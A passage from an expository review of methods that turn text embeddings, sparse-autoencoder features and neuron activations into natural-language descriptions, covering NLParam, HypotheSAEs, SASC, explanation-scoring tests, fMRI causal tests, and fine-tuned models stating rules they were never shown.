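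NLParam then turns each direction back into words. It sorts a sample of texts by how well they match the direction and prompts a language model with the sorted list to describe the kind of text that tends to appear later. A verifier checks each suggested description against the texts, and NLParam keeps the descriptions for which the verifier's answers correlate best with the direction. After naming all the directions, it finds the description that contributes least to the model's fit, turns it back into a direction, refits that direction while the others stay fixed, and names it again. In the experiments, it repeated this refinement ten times.

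Zhong and colleagues tested NLParam on data with planted descriptions. In one dataset, each of 20 classes of newspaper articles had its own topic, place and language, such as sports articles about Japan in English. The table gives the average F1 score between the recovered and planted descriptions, for the full method and for versions with parts removed.

| Method | Clustering | Trends over time | Classification |
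|---|---|---|---|
| A language model proposes descriptions, with no fitting | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Fit directions and name them once | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Refine repeatedly, but with randomly chosen candidates | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

These results support the numerical approach, but less strongly than the gap between the first and last rows suggests. The version that chose candidates at random instead of using the directions still achieved most of the improvement, because it kept testing candidates against the data, which a direct search also does. Using the directions added another 0.05 to 0.08. On clustering, the full method also nearly matched k-means, a standard algorithm that produces no descriptions and scored 0.65, so requiring descriptions in English reduced accuracy very little.

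Zhong and colleagues also used NLParam to compare two language models, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus, which users had rated similarly overall. They found that users preferred Llama's answers when a question was "open-ended or thought-provoking" and Claude's when it was technical or contained code. The organization that collected the ratings had reached the same conclusion by hand.

The researchers acknowledge that NLParam is slow, because the verifier has to check every candidate description against every text, and that its descriptions are sometimes redundant. In one test, the same description, "a specific species of plant or animal", was its closest match for two planted topics, animals and plants.

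### Learning features before looking at the labels

When NLParam classifies texts, it fits its directions to the labels, so a direction can become any mixture of concepts that helps predict them. Such mixtures are hard to name. HypotheSAEs, a three-step method from Movva and colleagues, avoids this by learning its features without the labels.

**Train a sparse autoencoder.** The autoencoder turns each text's embedding e into a longer or shorter list of features z, and then tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

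z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₁) + b₂))

ê = W₂z + b₃

The network learns the values of W and b. TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the squared distance between the original embedding e and the rebuilt one, ê. For restaurant reviews, the researchers used 1,024 features, with at most 32 active for any one review. Each review mentions only a few of the things that reviews discuss, so features that each respond to one concept are an efficient way to rebuild its embedding. The number of features affects how specific they are. A small autoencoder might have one feature for any mention of price, while a larger one might have separate features for high and low prices.

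**Select the features that predict the label.** The researchers fit a linear model that predicts the label y from the features, with a penalty on the size of its coefficients β. It minimizes

(1/N) × Σ(yᵢ − zᵢ·β)² + λ × Σ|βₘ|

where N is the number of texts. The second term is an L1 penalty, and the whole technique is the lasso. If a feature improves the predictions by less than the penalty costs, its coefficient becomes exactly zero and it drops out. A larger λ removes more features, so the researchers adjust λ until the number they want remains, which was 20 in the main experiments.

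GPT-4o names each selected feature. It receives ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and writes a description that fits the first group and not the second. It does this three times with different texts. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then checks each description on 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts, and the researchers keep the description with the highest F1 score.

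The choice of texts affects the name. On a small collection of Wikipedia articles, using the top tenth of texts by activation produced names such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responded to European leaders more generally. The researchers widened the range to the top fifth, but acknowledge that deciding what is too specific takes judgment. The format also matters, since a single list sorted by activation, as in NLParam, gave an average F1 score 0.06 lower than two separate lists.

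### What a good name guarantees

The method selects features that predict the label, but the final hypotheses are descriptions of those features. Movva and colleagues' theorem, introduced earlier, connects the two. For any label between 0 and 1, it limits how far the separation S can change when a description replaces a feature:

|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ δ

If a feature is closely related to the label and a description is close to the feature, the description cannot be too far from the label. They call this a triangle inequality.

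The 1,000 restaurant reviews show where δ comes from. Suppose a feature is active on the 200 flagged reviews, and "mentions food poisoning" describes it with precision 0.80 and recall 0.60. Of those 200 reviews, 40% do not match the description. Labels lie between 0 and 1, so the average label can differ by at most 0.40 between the reviews that activate the feature and those that match the description. The same disagreements can change the average for the remaining reviews by at most 0.10, because there are at least four times as many of those reviews. The two bounds add up to the δ of 0.50 calculated earlier.

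Now suppose a better description matches 189 reviews, including 170 of the 200 that activate the feature. Its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.85.

| | Precision 0.80, recall 0.60 | Precision 0.90, recall 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the average where the signal is on | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Largest change in the average where the signal is off | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| δ | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Guaranteed separation if the feature's is 0.30 | None | 0.11 |

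For a feature with a separation of 0.30, the first description's separation could be zero, but the theorem guarantees that the second's is at least 0.11.

Many features are too weakly related to the label for the theorem to help. In the researchers' data on news headlines, the significant hypotheses had separations between 0.09 and 0.26. For the theorem to guarantee anything about a feature with a separation of 0.15, its description would need precision and recall above 0.85, even if the feature were very rare. The method also chooses names by an F1 score that compares strongly and weakly activating texts, whereas the theorem requires precision and recall across all texts. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for accurate names, but it does not certify the names that the method finds.

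Movva and colleagues also tested whether more accurate names predict better. They took the 20 most predictive features of restaurant reviews, generated ten names for each, and compared the name with the highest F1 score to the one with the lowest. The median F1 score was 0.79 for the best names and 0.53 for the worst. On 10,000 held-out reviews, the best names together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings (R² = 0.76), while the worst explained 61%. For 17 of the 20 features, the name with the higher F1 score also predicted ratings better by itself.

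For example, the best name for one feature was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", with an R² of 0.10. The worst name, which was about the restaurant trying to respond to a problem or complaint, had an R² of 0.003. Both sets of names described the same features, so the difference came entirely from the wording.

### Comparison with other methods

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with NLParam, HypoGeniC and BERTopic, which groups texts with similar embeddings and names the groups. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of three tasks: predicting which of two headlines got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and which party a speaker in Congress belonged to. The researchers counted a hypothesis as significant if it still helped predict the label on held-out data in a regression that also included the method's other 19 hypotheses. The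 significance threshold was 0.0025 (0.05/20).

| | HypotheSAEs | NLParam | BERTopic | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines: significant hypotheses | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Headlines: AUC | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Reviews: significant hypotheses | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Reviews: R² | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Speeches: significant hypotheses | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Speeches: AUC | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
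| Total significant, out of 60 | 45 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Cost for speeches | $1.29 | $69.92 | $0.19 | $11.02 |
| Time for speeches | 18 minutes | 15 hours | 3 minutes | 10 hours |

The difference in cost comes from how often each method calls a language model. Once the autoencoder is trained, it calculates every feature of a text in one quick step. HypotheSAEs needs a language model only to name and check the selected features. NLParam and HypoGeniC use a language model to test hypotheses on the training texts, so their costs rise with the size of the dataset. At January 2025 prices, running either on all 200,000 reviews would have cost more than $500 and taken 78 hours, so the researchers gave these two methods at most 20,000 texts per task.

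The two methods were at a disadvantage on reviews and speeches because their data was limited. On headlines, all four methods used the full training set of 8,800 pairs, and HypotheSAEs still found three times as many significant hypotheses as NLParam. The comparison was less even for HypoGeniC, which used GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses while the others used GPT-4o.

HypotheSAEs also found fewer distinct patterns than its count of significant hypotheses suggests. Six of the 15 for reviews are about bad service or badly behaved staff, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". With 10,000 held-out reviews, a regression can detect small differences between hypotheses that a restaurant owner would consider the same.

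HypoGeniC's slightly better score on reviews came largely from hypotheses that restate the rating, such as the one about disappointment quoted earlier, which had an R² of 0.67 by itself. HypotheSAEs' hypothesis about food poisoning had an R² of only 0.02, although reviews that mentioned food poisoning had 2.3 fewer stars on average. R² depends on how common a pattern is as well as how large its effect is, so a rare but serious problem adds little to it. R² alone is not enough to choose between methods for learning why customers are unhappy.

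The researchers also tested whether each method could recover planted rules. They labeled a Wikipedia article as positive if it belonged to any of five topics, such as episodes of *The Simpsons*, and used each method to generate five hypotheses. HypotheSAEs' average F1 score against the true topics was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other two. On a similar test with bills from Congress, HypotheSAEs scored 0.67 and BERTopic 0.65. Both tests involve recognizing topics, the task BERTopic was designed for, so they provide less evidence about patterns of style or argument.

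HypotheSAEs also added to what older methods had found. An earlier study of speeches in Congress had listed 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. The hypotheses were easier to interpret than the phrases. The earlier list included "oil companies" as a phrase typical of Democrats, which leaves open whether they were praising or attacking the companies. The corresponding hypothesis was that a speech "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

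Other evaluations of sparse autoencoders have been less favorable. Peng and colleagues, who include Movva, review two large studies in which autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives or failed to improve on them. In one, researchers trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using an autoencoder's features did no better than those using the language model's own activations. Peng and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because the features are an imperfect copy of the activations and contain less information. The results are consistent with their advice to use autoencoders mainly for discovering concepts. They also mean that a simpler classifier may be better at detecting a concept once it has been found.

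### Controlling for other variables

A feature can predict a label for reasons that do not interest the researcher. For example, HypotheSAEs' strongest sign of a Republican speaker was "I ask unanimous consent", the phrase that ExperiGen traced to the majority party. Because HypotheSAEs fixes its features before selecting any, researchers can address this problem by changing only the selection step. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) proposes two ways to do this. A covariate is another variable that might account for a pattern, such as the type of speech.

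One method compares texts only with others of the same type. Suppose that half of all speeches are procedural, and that Republicans give 70% of the procedural speeches and 40% of the rest. A phrase that appears in 80% of procedural speeches, whichever party is speaking, and in no others will seem to indicate a Republican speaker. Republicans give 70% of the speeches with the phrase, but only 45% of those without it. The method replaces each feature and label with its difference from the average for that type of speech. This removes the association, because within each type the phrase is unrelated to party. The method also gives more weight to texts of rare types, so that common types do not dominate the selection.

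This does not work if a pattern reverses direction between types of text, because the opposite effects cancel out. Xu and colleagues therefore multiply each original feature by the covariate and add the products as new features. The lasso can then select a feature that matters in only one type of text, or that has opposite effects in different types.

Both methods were tested on bills from Congress with planted differences. When the relevant topics were rare in one of the two collections, the subtraction method had an average F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary lasso and 0.21 for the multiplication method. When the differences reversed between time periods, the multiplication method scored 0.58, the ordinary lasso 0.36 and the subtraction method 0.34. Researchers therefore need some idea of which situation they face before choosing a method. Giving a language model sample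 texts labeled with their covariates was no substitute for either method, and the model scored only 0.08 in the test with rare topics.

On real data, the benefits were modest. In transcripts of mathematics lessons, the ordinary lasso found that teachers who were better at correcting students' mistakes managed behavior differently. After controlling for behavior management, the new method found differences in teaching, such as whether teachers followed up with particular students about their needs. In speeches from Congress, however, procedural language remained prominent even after the researchers controlled for it. Experts gave hypotheses found only by the new method an average of 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.5 for those found only by the ordinary lasso. These averages cover just five hypotheses per method, with two experts for each dataset, so the difference could easily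 be due to chance.

### Testing every feature

People can also do the naming themselves. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied judges' decisions using defendants' mug shots, and had people describe the patterns a model had found in the photographs. People may notice visual features that a language model would overlook. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* objects that such methods usually leave researchers to decide which features to test, so they may choose the ones they like, even unconsciously. It proposes testing every feature and naming only the ones that pass.

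The proposal is also intended for small datasets. An economist might ask a few hundred people to explain their views after half of them have read some new information. That is too little text to train an autoencoder, so the method uses one that other researchers trained on the activations of a large language model. It records which of the autoencoder's 10,000 or so features are active anywhere in each person's answer, then tests whether the information made each feature more or less common.

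With so many tests, chance findings become a serious problem. Suppose the information affects 100 of the 10,000 features. At the usual 5% threshold, about 495 of the other 9,900 will also appear significant. Even if the tests detect all 100 real effects, 83% of the discoveries will be false. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.000005, which few real effects could pass in a small study.

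The proposed method instead controls the probability of making k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k in advance. With k = 5, there is at most a 5% chance of five or more. To set the threshold, the method simulates data with no real effects. It multiplies each person's deviations from the average by a random number, recalculates all 10,000 test statistics and records the fifth largest. After many repetitions, it sets the threshold at the value that the fifth largest statistic exceeded only 5% of the time. Each person's features all get the same random number, so related features still tend to occur together in the simulation. This makes the threshold less strict than one that allows for the worst possible case.

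*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* proves that this control holds in large samples even when there are far more features than people, provided k is small. Researchers can check whether their k is small enough by randomly assigning people to imaginary treatments. Any effects the method then finds must be false, so finding many more than k suggests that k may be too large.

Testing every feature also avoids a weakness of the lasso, which may discard a feature that is strongly affected but too rare to improve overall predictions. The guarantee covers the numerical features but not their names. A language model could give a misleading description of a feature that really did change, so the method scores each description separately on texts that were not used to write it.

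### Comparing the outputs of language models

Jiang and colleagues use the same kind of autoencoder to find differences in how language models behave. They pass each model's answers through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose autoencoder has about 65,000 features, and look for features that are more common in one model's answers than in the others'. The method uses only the reader's activations, so it also works on models whose internal workings are secret.

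In a test with known differences, one model answered the same questions in various tones, and most of the method's top features matched the true tone or were related to it. The researchers then compared Grok-4's answers to 1,000 prompts with those of nine other leading models. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further conversation 46 points more often. One prompt described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 replied that the riddle had not mentioned a basket and answered several possible versions of the question.

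For each proposed difference, another language model checked every answer to confirm how common the behavior was. The differences found this way were larger on average than those proposed by a language model that compared the answers directly, and finding them cost between a half and an eighth as much. But the autoencoder's original labels were not always reliable, so the researchers had to relabel the 200 features that differed most before drawing conclusions.

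Jiang and colleagues also applied the method to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They found that newer models discussed trade-offs more often and, from GPT-4.1 onward, offered follow-up help tailored to the question. The features also suggested that newer models were more likely to treat objects as people when playing a character. The researchers confirmed this with 185 new role-playing prompts, on which GPT-5 treated objects as people almost every time.

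Finally, they searched for habits that a model might have picked up from its training data. In 10,000 examples used to train Tulu-3, an open model, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". To test whether the model had learned this habit from the data, the researchers wrote new prompts. Tulu-3 used the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even for programming questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model without this training, never used it.

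## The case for describing a module by the text it responds to

Every numerical method ends with naming a feature, and the same task arises for a single neuron or any other text module. Some researchers think this can be done without knowing how the module works. They run many texts through it, see which ones activate it, and have a language model say what those texts have in common.

The weak point is the language model, which will usually propose a common theme for a list of phrases whether or not the module responds to that theme. Supporters of this approach therefore insist on also testing the description on text that wasn't used to produce it.

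### Summarize and score

Singh and colleagues, who introduced the term "text module" in 2023, proposed a method called SASC, short for Summarize and Score. It has four steps:

1. Run every distinct three-word phrase from a large collection of text through the module and rank the phrases by response.
2. Give GPT-3 a random 30 of the top 50 phrases and have it propose five candidate descriptions of their common theme.
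3. Have GPT-3 write ten sentences that fit each candidate and ten that do not.
4. Run the new sentences through the module and keep the candidate with the highest score.

The score is

score = (average response to fitting sentences − average response to other sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the module's responses to the original collection. Dividing by σ puts modules with different scales on a common footing.

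Suppose that a module responds to descriptions of preparing food, and most strongly to slicing and frying. Its σ is 0.40, and it gives these average responses to the sentences written for three candidates:

| Candidate | Fitting sentences | Other sentences | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| Food preparation | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Slicing and frying | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 2.3 |

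"Vegetables" correctly scores low, because vegetables often appear in recipes but don't excite this module. But "slicing and frying" also scores higher than the more complete "food preparation", because a description's score doesn't drop when it leaves out text that the module responds to less strongly. A high score therefore means that text fitting the description excites the module, though the module may also respond to other text.

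SASC needs no verifier because the module supplies the score, but it needs a language model that can write text to fit a description. It can find only themes that occur in the original collection, so a collection without any mathematics is unlikely to lead to a description about mathematics.

To check the method against known answers, Singh and colleagues built 54 modules with planted rules, such as "related to math". Each module embeds a text and measures how close that embedding is to the embedding of the planted phrase. The researchers judged by hand whether SASC's description meant the same as the planted one.

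| Condition | SASC | Without the scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from a relevant dataset | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Random noise added to the module's responses | 68% | 46% |

The scoring step helped most when the module was noisy, but the researchers added noise only while ranking the phrases. The scoring step therefore worked with clean responses, an unfair advantage that it would not have with noisy brain scans.

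Two older methods, one based on gradients and one on topic models, recovered about 10% of the planted rules. Replacing GPT-3 with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 for either of its tasks made little difference. SASC's mistakes were often close to the right answer, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory", but it described a module for ungrammatical text merely as "language". Descriptions with higher scores were more likely to be right, so the score gives some indication of which ones to trust.

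In *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university course, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) suspect that the 88% is inflated because the phrases came from the same datasets as the planted rules. The modules were also easy to describe because each was built around a short phrase, so a concise description existed.

Singh and colleagues applied SASC to features of BERT, a language model from 2018, that earlier researchers had extracted with a forerunner of sparse autoencoders. They compared SASC's descriptions with 31 that people had written for the same features. SASC's descriptions scored an average of 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for the human ones, and scored higher 61% of the time.

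This evidence is weaker than it seems. SASC selects its descriptions to maximize this score, while the people who labeled the features didn't know about it. Winning 61% of 31 comparisons could also easily be luck. Some of the human labels described structure. For example, SASC's description of a feature that people had labeled "repetitive structure detector" was "versions or translations". A language model is unlikely to detect a repeated structure from a list of three-word phrases.

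The same limitation may explain why scores fell in BERT's deeper layers, whose features can depend on more of the surrounding text. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC misses patterns that need a long context. When a simple classifier selected 25 features for sorting news by topic, SASC's descriptions were relevant to the task for 96% of them, but for recognizing emotions in tweets the figure was only 35%.

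### Predicting activations from a description

A more demanding test is to predict the module's response to text that nobody wrote with the description in mind. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced such a test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, at about the same time as SASC appeared. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019.

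GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives only the description and some other excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if the description doesn't help predict the activations.

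A description's score depends heavily on the choice of excerpts. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If an eight-token text contains "stop" twice, but only once after "don't", the feature activates on just that one. A simulator given the overly broad description "the word 'stop'" predicts activation on both, so the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.65. In a text where the only "stop" follows "don't", the same description scores 1. Most excerpts chosen for strongly activating the feature are like this second text. Adding random excerpts helps little, because few of them contain "stop" at all.

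Bills and colleagues mostly scored descriptions on a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts. They also tried a direct test of how much a description captures, by running GPT-2 XL with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones. If D is the average change in the model's predictions of the next token, the score is

1 − D(simulated activations) / D(neuron's average activation)

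A perfect simulation leaves the predictions unchanged and scores 1, while a simulation scores 0 if it does no better than holding the neuron at its average value. This test took too much computation to run routinely, and the researchers found the correlation a reasonable substitute.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. They acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, that most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Scores also fell in later layers and in larger models, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on the most capable models. A later audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found that even the highest-scoring descriptions were far from faithful.

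The scores may be low because many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe. They alternated between describing a combination and adjusting it to match the simulator's predictions more closely. Atkinson and Feucht report that in one layer this raised the average score from 0.147 for single neurons to 0.718. The layer therefore contains describable combinations, but the result does not show that GPT-2 XL uses them, because the method optimized for high scores.

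### Scoring the features of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, and simulating each one token by token takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that this precision is mostly unnecessary. A typical feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of texts, so a description mainly needs to distinguish the texts that activate the feature from those that don't.

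They proposed several tests based on this idea that need less compute. In detection, a language model reads the description and a passage and decides whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. Embedding scoring measures how similar the passage's embedding is to the description's, without a language model's judgment. To compare the tests, they had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts that activated the features.

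| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600–$18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

The first three costs are for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, with 100 passages per feature. Except for embedding scoring, the cheaper tests agreed with people about as well as simulation did. Paulo and colleagues released their software as Delphi. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Delphi and OpenAI's simulation method dominate current practice, and Delphi costs about 150 times less.

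The cheaper tests also exposed a problem with describing a feature from its strongest examples, as SASC and Bills et al. do. Such descriptions are concise and specific, but they often fail on passages that activate the feature more weakly. Scoring them only on strong examples hides this failure. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths covered more of the feature's behavior, though some were too vague to be useful.

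Some features may be better described by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have nothing simple in common. They therefore also scored descriptions of how a feature changes the model's output when researchers amplify it. Features whose input descriptions scored poorly tended to do slightly better on this test.

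Recent studies mostly use some form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders, which scores a description by the share of new passages that the judge classifies correctly. In *C²R* (2026), a language model writes each description from 15 passages, and GPT-5-mini tests it on 15 others. GPT-5-mini's judgments matched people's 97.3% of the time. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the judge instead ranks 50 documents by how strongly they should activate the feature, and the score is the rank correlation with the true order.

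*ScopeSAE* (2026) omits the test on new text. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a feature most, then writes a description and grades the feature against a rubric. The grade reflects how coherent GPT-4o judges those passages to be, and a test on new text is supposed to check that judgment.

The scores are not very stable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features of a small model, Pythia-160M, while varying one part of the procedure at a time. Across four collections of text, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. The average detection score, measured as an AUC, was steadier, at 0.66 to 0.69.

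These averages hid large changes in individual features' scores. When the researchers drew a different random sample of activating passages from the same collection, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. The choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. A small difference in average score is therefore poor evidence that one autoencoder is easier to interpret than another. Singling out a feature because its description scored well once is even riskier.

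Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, but here its scores changed considerably when the researchers reworded a description without changing its meaning. Simulation and detection scores changed little. This is an important weakness in fuzzing, because a test of a description's meaning should not depend on its wording.

A method can also score well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features. Neuronpedia cuts most of its activating passages so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979, while the language models that read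 the descriptions averaged 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the website had marked, but a rule that only counts the marks, and so depends less on the reconstruction, reached 0.969.

Chen found a similar problem in OpenAI's data, which lists each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first. On a sample of 400 neurons, GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average, while predicting activity throughout the first five excerpts and nowhere else scored 0.227.

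These results don't mean that the language models relied on these shortcuts. GPT-4 was not given the order of the excerpts, and in the few fuzzing cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models usually gave the right one. But a score of 0.838 is little evidence on its own that the descriptions are accurate, because a rule that uses no description scores higher. Chen therefore cut new passages at random points and compared each feature's own description with one from another feature. With the right descriptions, a commercial model called Jev averaged a simulation score of 0.331, against 0.013 with the wrong ones. The open model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the wrong ones. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, though much less than the original scores suggested.

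*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used a language model and one collection of text to describe features of an autoencoder for medical text, then tested the descriptions on five other collections. The descriptions predicted activations on all five, which is good evidence that they did not just summarize the first collection. But lists of characteristic keywords did almost as well, so some of the information in the descriptions may not need a sentence.

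### From a model of the brain to the brain

The method has a use in brain research that it lacks with autoencoders, because scientists can test a description on something other than the model it came from. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers can predict these signals very well by converting the words a person hears into a language model's activations, then fitting a formula that turns the activations into a predicted response for each voxel. The formula is a text module, but nobody can tell from its weights what the voxel responds to.

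Singh and colleagues fitted such modules to brain recordings of three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories, and used SASC to describe 1,500 of the modules. For one voxel, the top phrases included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and SASC's description was "food preparation". Text written from the descriptions strongly excited the modules, with an average score of 1.27 standard deviations, but the modules may still have been inaccurate models of the brain.

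To find out, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) scanned the same three people again in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*. *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the work, according to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* (June 2026).

The researchers chose 17 voxels per person, favoring those for which two modules, built on different language models, predicted strong responses to the same phrases. GPT-4 then wrote stories with one paragraph for each voxel. Within a single plot, one paragraph might focus on food preparation and the next on laughter or directions. The participants read these stories on a screen at about the pace of speech. For each voxel, the researchers compared the average response during its own paragraph with the average during all the others.

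The response was higher for 41 of the 51 voxels, when about half would be expected if the descriptions were useless. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations and was statistically significant in each person. Because the researchers created the text from the descriptions, the result shows that something in the paragraphs caused the response, which makes it much stronger evidence than a correlation in existing recordings.

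The effect was far smaller than the modules predicted. For the participant who read the most stories, the predicted increase averaged 1.49 standard deviations, but the measured increase averaged only 0.26. Part of the gap comes from noise in the scans, and part from paragraphs that focus on one theme more heavily than any text the modules had learned from. After allowing for both, the researchers estimated that an increase of 0.53 to 0.83 was possible, so the stories achieved about a third to a half of that. Responses to "measurements" and "food preparation" rose by 0.79 and 0.60, while responses to "surprise" and "emotion" fell.

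Antonello and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to the modules. GPT-4 was probably not the cause, since the paragraphs matched their descriptions and activated the modules. Across all three people, voxels responded more strongly when their two modules agreed more closely, so researchers can partly predict, before paying for a scan, which descriptions it will support.

The experiment also tested slightly more than the descriptions. GPT-4's instructions for each paragraph included some of the phrases that had excited the module, which are more specific than a label like "food preparation". The paragraphs also raised the response of other voxels with the same description, but by 0.14 standard deviations instead of 0.19. Many voxels also responded to paragraphs on related themes, such as directions and locations. A voxel described as "birthdays" did respond more to the birthday paragraphs,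 but the researchers doubt that any part of the brain specializes in birthdays. They think social gatherings are more likely. A successful test therefore doesn't show how broad the true pattern is.

Many voxels probably respond to several things. Modules based on a single yes-or-no question about the text predicted responses only about half as well as the full modules. When the researchers wrote paragraphs for two different descriptions of the same voxel, usually the paragraphs for only one description worked.

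The method gave clearer results for larger regions whose functions scientists already partly understood. It produced "body parts" for a region known to respond to bodies and "scenes and settings" for one known to respond to places, and the matching paragraphs raised activity in all eight regions tested. Three of these regions respond to places, and the paragraphs for each one also excited the other two. The researchers therefore searched for descriptions that excited one region but not its neighbors. "Location names" succeeded for the first region and "unappetizing foods" for the second, but "spatial positioning and directions" excited all three. "Unappetizing foods" correctly predicts a difference between neighboring regions, but it seems unlikely to describe what a place region does.

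Antonello and colleagues also used the method to look for regions that nobody had identified. They divided the prefrontal cortex of two participants into more than 1,100 small overlapping or neighboring patches and kept the 201 with the most stable descriptions. In one person, 47 of 73 patches responded significantly to stories matching their descriptions, but in the other only 21 of 128 did. Some of these patches responded to dialogue, clock times or one person noticing another, often in similar places in both brains. They are promising candidates for further study, but the evidence comes from only two people with very different success rates.

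Finally, the researchers used a failed search as evidence for the view, held by some neuroscientists, that the five main regions of the brain's language network all do the same job. The method found no story that would raise activity in one region while lowering it in the rest, which supports this view if the method would have found a difference that existed. But it had also failed to find a description that set the third place region apart from its neighbors, so it may have missed a difference between the language regions.

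## The case for training a model to describe itself

An outside observer has to infer a pattern from the texts that activate a module or from a model's predictions, while the model already contains the pattern and uses it to produce its outputs. Some researchers therefore think that a language model, or a copy of it, could learn to describe what it has learned better than an outsider could. One objection is that language models often give plausible explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer. Supporters reply that researchers can train and test self-description like any other skill.

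### Rules that the training data never stated

Language models can sometimes state a rule that was never written out in their training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that is, training them further on new examples. In one experiment, the examples gave distances and directions between known cities and "City 50337", which was Paris, though no example identified it. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away, so the model could not just copy the location of a nearby one. After training on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time.

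The question contained no distances, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned in training. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and could not write out its reasoning.

Another experiment used 19 simple functions with random names, and the examples gave only inputs and outputs. GPT-3.5 could then write a correct Python definition for most of the simplest functions, such as x + 14. It also correctly defined x + 883, which probably appeared rarely in its earlier training data. It did worse on functions that combined multiplication and addition.

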